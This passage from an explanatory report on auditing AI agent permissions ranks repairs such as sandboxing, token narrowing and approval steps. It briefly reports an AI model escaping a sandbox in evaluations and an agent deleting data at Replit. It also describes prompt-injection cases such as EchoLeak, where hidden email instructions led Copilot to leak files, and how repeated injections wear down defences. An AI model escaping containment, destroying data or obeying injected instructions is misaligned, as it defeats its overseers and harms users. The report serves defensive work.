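The entries also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the GitHub connector attack under supply-chain weaknesses, in fourth place, and the Replit deletion under rogue agents, in tenth. Both labels are defensible, but the agent's permissions determined how much it could expose or destroy in each case. An auditor who counted only the incidents listed under identity and privilege would miss both.

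Another OWASP list, part of a draft system for scoring agent risks, explicitly ranks them by experts' assessments of severity. Tool misuse is first and access control violations are second. Manipulation of the agent's goals is tenth, although the similar entry on the December list is first. The two projects define their categories differently, so the lists don't contradict each other outright, but a nine-place difference is a good reason not to treat either order as a measurement.

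OWASP has been more open about its method for a third list, which covers applications built on language models in general. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition gave about 75% of the weight to votes by practitioners and 25% to data on 7,714 incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first, but wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the same reasoning could justify a high rank for almost any risk with few incidents.

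"Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act, rose from sixth place to third on that list. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sponsors the project, says expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

All these lists rank kinds of risk across many organisations, whereas an auditor has to decide which fault to repair on one machine. Prompt injection may be the most important attack on agents in general and still do little harm when the agent can reach only a copy of some public code. OWASP similarly recommends assuming that an attacker using prompt injection will eventually get past the model's defences, and limiting what the model can do and what its output can reach. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a related principle called "least agency", under which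 an agent gets only as much freedom to act as a safe, limited task requires.

### Excess permission as an audit finding

In a regulated business, excess permission can cause trouble before any agent misuses it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents fetch credit records, verify documents and look up company policies. They settled about four in five cases on the same day, while the earlier process typically took two or three days.

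The company's access management system was designed for accounts that each belonged to an employee with a defined job. It couldn't limit a login to one agent's task, so the agents received service accounts (accounts meant for software) with far more permissions than they needed. Reviewers found some permissions that no role justified. The agents hadn't abused these permissions, and nobody had attacked the agents, but the reviewers still recorded a failure because the company had to show that an agent couldn't exceed its job.

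On Marta's laptop, the equivalent finding would be the 92 excess pairs. Her employer couldn't dismiss them just because the agent has only ever edited the shop's code.

The study is a first-hand account of a single deployment at an unnamed company, so outsiders can't check it. The agents had their own accounts, so it is evidence about excess authority but not about running as the user. Guda and colleagues say the worst problems were logs that nobody could match to individual cases and an outdated policy that made the agents demand unnecessary checks from customers. They considered excess permission less serious. US law requires a lender to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so a log that doesn't show the reasons for a refusal is a serious fault even if the agent has only the access it needs. For an agent that makes decisions about people, fixing the records may be as urgent as fixing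 the permissions.

### The objection that broad access makes agents useful

Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* argues that OpenClaw succeeded because of its broad access. People want an assistant that can work across apps to read an email, update the customer records and arrange the next meeting. But the separation between apps also protects them. A thief with a stolen login to the sales system can't open the payroll system, but an agent with access to both removes that protection. Auth0 ran 10,000 simulated attacks on several types of agent and concluded that those with broad access were vulnerable, while those that nobody could exploit were little better than ordinary single-purpose apps.

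Auth0, which sells access-control software, recommends changing an agent's permissions with each task. That fits Marta's case well, because removing the 92 excess pairs doesn't make her agent any worse at fixing the test. To be useful, an agent needs the access its task requires, which can be much narrower than its user's.

The objection is stronger for a personal assistant. If Ruth wants one agent to handle her mail, calendar and invoices all day, it needs most of its broad access, and removing the excess won't reduce the worst outcome by much. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in June 2025, is an example of the remaining risk. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would collect the user's files and send data out through trusted Microsoft addresses without the user clicking anything. Auth0 notes that Copilot had permission for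 each step.

For such an agent, the better fixes are to split the work among several agents, so that the one reading strangers' mail can't open the invoices, and to require approval before anything leaves the company. Both make the assistant less convenient for Ruth. She may reasonably accept more risk for an assistant that saves her an hour a day than for one that saves her five minutes, as long as the risk is hers and not her clients'.

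### Whether approval or better models would be enough

Approval prompts did poorly in Anthropic's August study, but the company's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, which seriously challenges the argument for isolation. If it blocked the same share of harmful actions in the invented example, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 1.1, close to the 0.5 from limiting the agent's reach. With the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's test on real cases, the expected loss would be 1.7. These rates come from particular tests, and the harmful actions a company faces may be harder or easier to catch.

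The two repairs also work well together. With a reviewer that blocks 89% of harmful actions and a loss limited to 5, the expected loss is about 0.06. The choice between them is therefore mostly about which to install first.

Isolation has the better claim because a reviewer sees only what passes through it, and the Nx malware could read its victims' files without any agent. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model follows one injected instruction in 100, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

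$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Reducing an attack's success rate from 5% to 1% per attempt is real progress, but it doesn't protect a mailbox that anyone can write to, because attackers can keep trying.

An agent that asks for human approval too often can also train its user to approve requests just to make them stop. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login requests to that person's phone until they tap "approve". One remedy it mentions is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task instead of every step. NIST also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions may ask for a password, and so gain an identity that nobody meant to give it.

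The six agencies still want a person to approve actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval is most useful for these actions because isolation can't remove a dangerous permission that the task requires.

More capable models may also be better at escaping a sandbox, and OpenAI's did escape one during the company's internal evaluations in July 2026. That is a reason to keep valuable credentials off the machine altogether rather than rely on a sandbox alone, but it doesn't justify relying on the model instead.

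### Open ports and flaws under attack

An exposed control page or a flaw that attackers are already using should come first. If an OpenClaw control page is open to the internet without a password, a stranger can use everything the agent can reach, and closing the page may take five minutes. If the chance of a break-in this week is 50% and the loss would be 100, the expected loss this week is 50. The ordinary 10% yearly risk of the same loss comes to about 0.2 a week, so it can wait until the afternoon.

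In March 2026, somebody put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent programs use to contact AI models. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that people downloaded the malicious version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. Anyone who had installed it needed to remove it and replace any credentials it could have read. Those steps should have come before building a sandbox, which can't recover a stolen key.

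Still, an agent that was already isolated would have had fewer keys to steal. Once the emergency is over, running as the user without isolation ranks first again, because there will be another flaw and nobody knows which program it will be in.

### A machine with nothing valuable on it

Suppose Marta rents a new server for one afternoon. She creates one account, copies some public code onto the server, and lets an agent run there without restrictions. The agent runs as the user without a sandbox, but the account doesn't give access to anything else, so the server itself isolates the agent. She can delete the server in the evening. An auditor should record the finding and rank it low.

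Many machines that people describe as empty are not. An old laptop may still have a browser session from last year, and a rented server may be able to connect to the rest of the company's cloud account. The auditor should therefore test the owner's claim that there is nothing on the machine.

An attacker who takes over an agent on a machine with no credentials can still use the machine to send spam, attack other websites or run up a bill. The harm is usually much smaller than losing a customer database, and a spending limit and a short list of permitted sites will reduce it.

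The low ranking also holds only until somebody signs in to an account on the server. If Marta logs in to her mail there for convenience, the agent can read her messages, and the auditor has to rank the finding again.

### Cloud tokens and local isolation

Some people would say that the local computer is a distraction, because the valuable things are online and can be reached from anywhere with a token. The comparison of cases mostly supports this view. So do the counts for Marta's laptop, where the same sandbox left 5 pairs with a broker for one repository and 83 with her broad token inside. A company spends its money badly if it installs sandboxes everywhere and then puts administrators' tokens in them.

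But a company can narrow the permissions of only the tokens it knows about. PocketOS's founder, for example, didn't know what his token could do. A sandbox that hides everything outside the project folder also hides the tokens nobody has listed and the ones Marta needs with full permissions for her own work. It keeps the agent out of her terminal's startup file too.

Both repairs are therefore needed, and their order depends on where the agent runs. On a person's everyday computer, isolation comes first because it removes more access at once. For an agent that runs in a cloud service and has never run on anyone's laptop, an auditor should start with the token or role, which accounts for nearly the whole finding.

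### An order of repair

For an agent like Marta's, on an everyday computer with valuable logins, this order follows from the argument:

1. Deal with anything already in progress. Close control pages that strangers can reach, update programs with flaws that attackers are using, and revoke credentials that may have leaked.
2. Remove any access that could do irreversible harm and that the task doesn't need. On Marta's laptop this is the saved login to the production account, which accounts for only four pairs but takes minutes to remove.
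3. Separate the agent from its user with a sandbox or an account of its own, and limit its files and its network together.
4. Give back only what the task needs, under the agent's own name if the service allows it.
5. Protect against the dangerous permissions that remain. Have the service demand a person's approval for them, and keep a backup that the agent can't delete.
6. Repeat the audit's tests under the same launch conditions, and practise suspending the agent while its user carries on working.

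The second, third and fourth steps together fix the problem of running as the user without isolation. The second comes before the others because it is quick, while a good sandbox may take days to set up.

Several conditions change the order:

| Condition | Change |
|---|---|
| The task itself needs a dangerous permission, such as changing the live database | Set up the backup and the approval before the sandbox |
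| The agent runs in a cloud service, away from anyone's computer | Start by narrowing its role or token |
| The machine is disposable and a search finds no useful credentials | Leave isolation until later, and search again after any new login |
| Several people share an agent that has its own account | First make sure it checks each person's rights, or a junior clerk may get the salary file through it |
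| The agent makes decisions that the law requires a company to explain | Repair the records at the same time as the permissions |
| Nobody can say what the agent is for | Stop it until somebody can, since there is no task to compare its access with |

The time a fix takes can also change the order. Suppose the shop's tests need Docker, which doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Marta's employer will take three weeks to set up a virtual machine. She should remove the production login and replace her broad repository token the same day, which leaves 15 pairs, and run the agent only while she is watching it until the virtual machine is ready. Her mailbox and the five servers would still be exposed for those three weeks, so she should also sign out of her mail before each session and move the SSH key to a device that the agent can't use.
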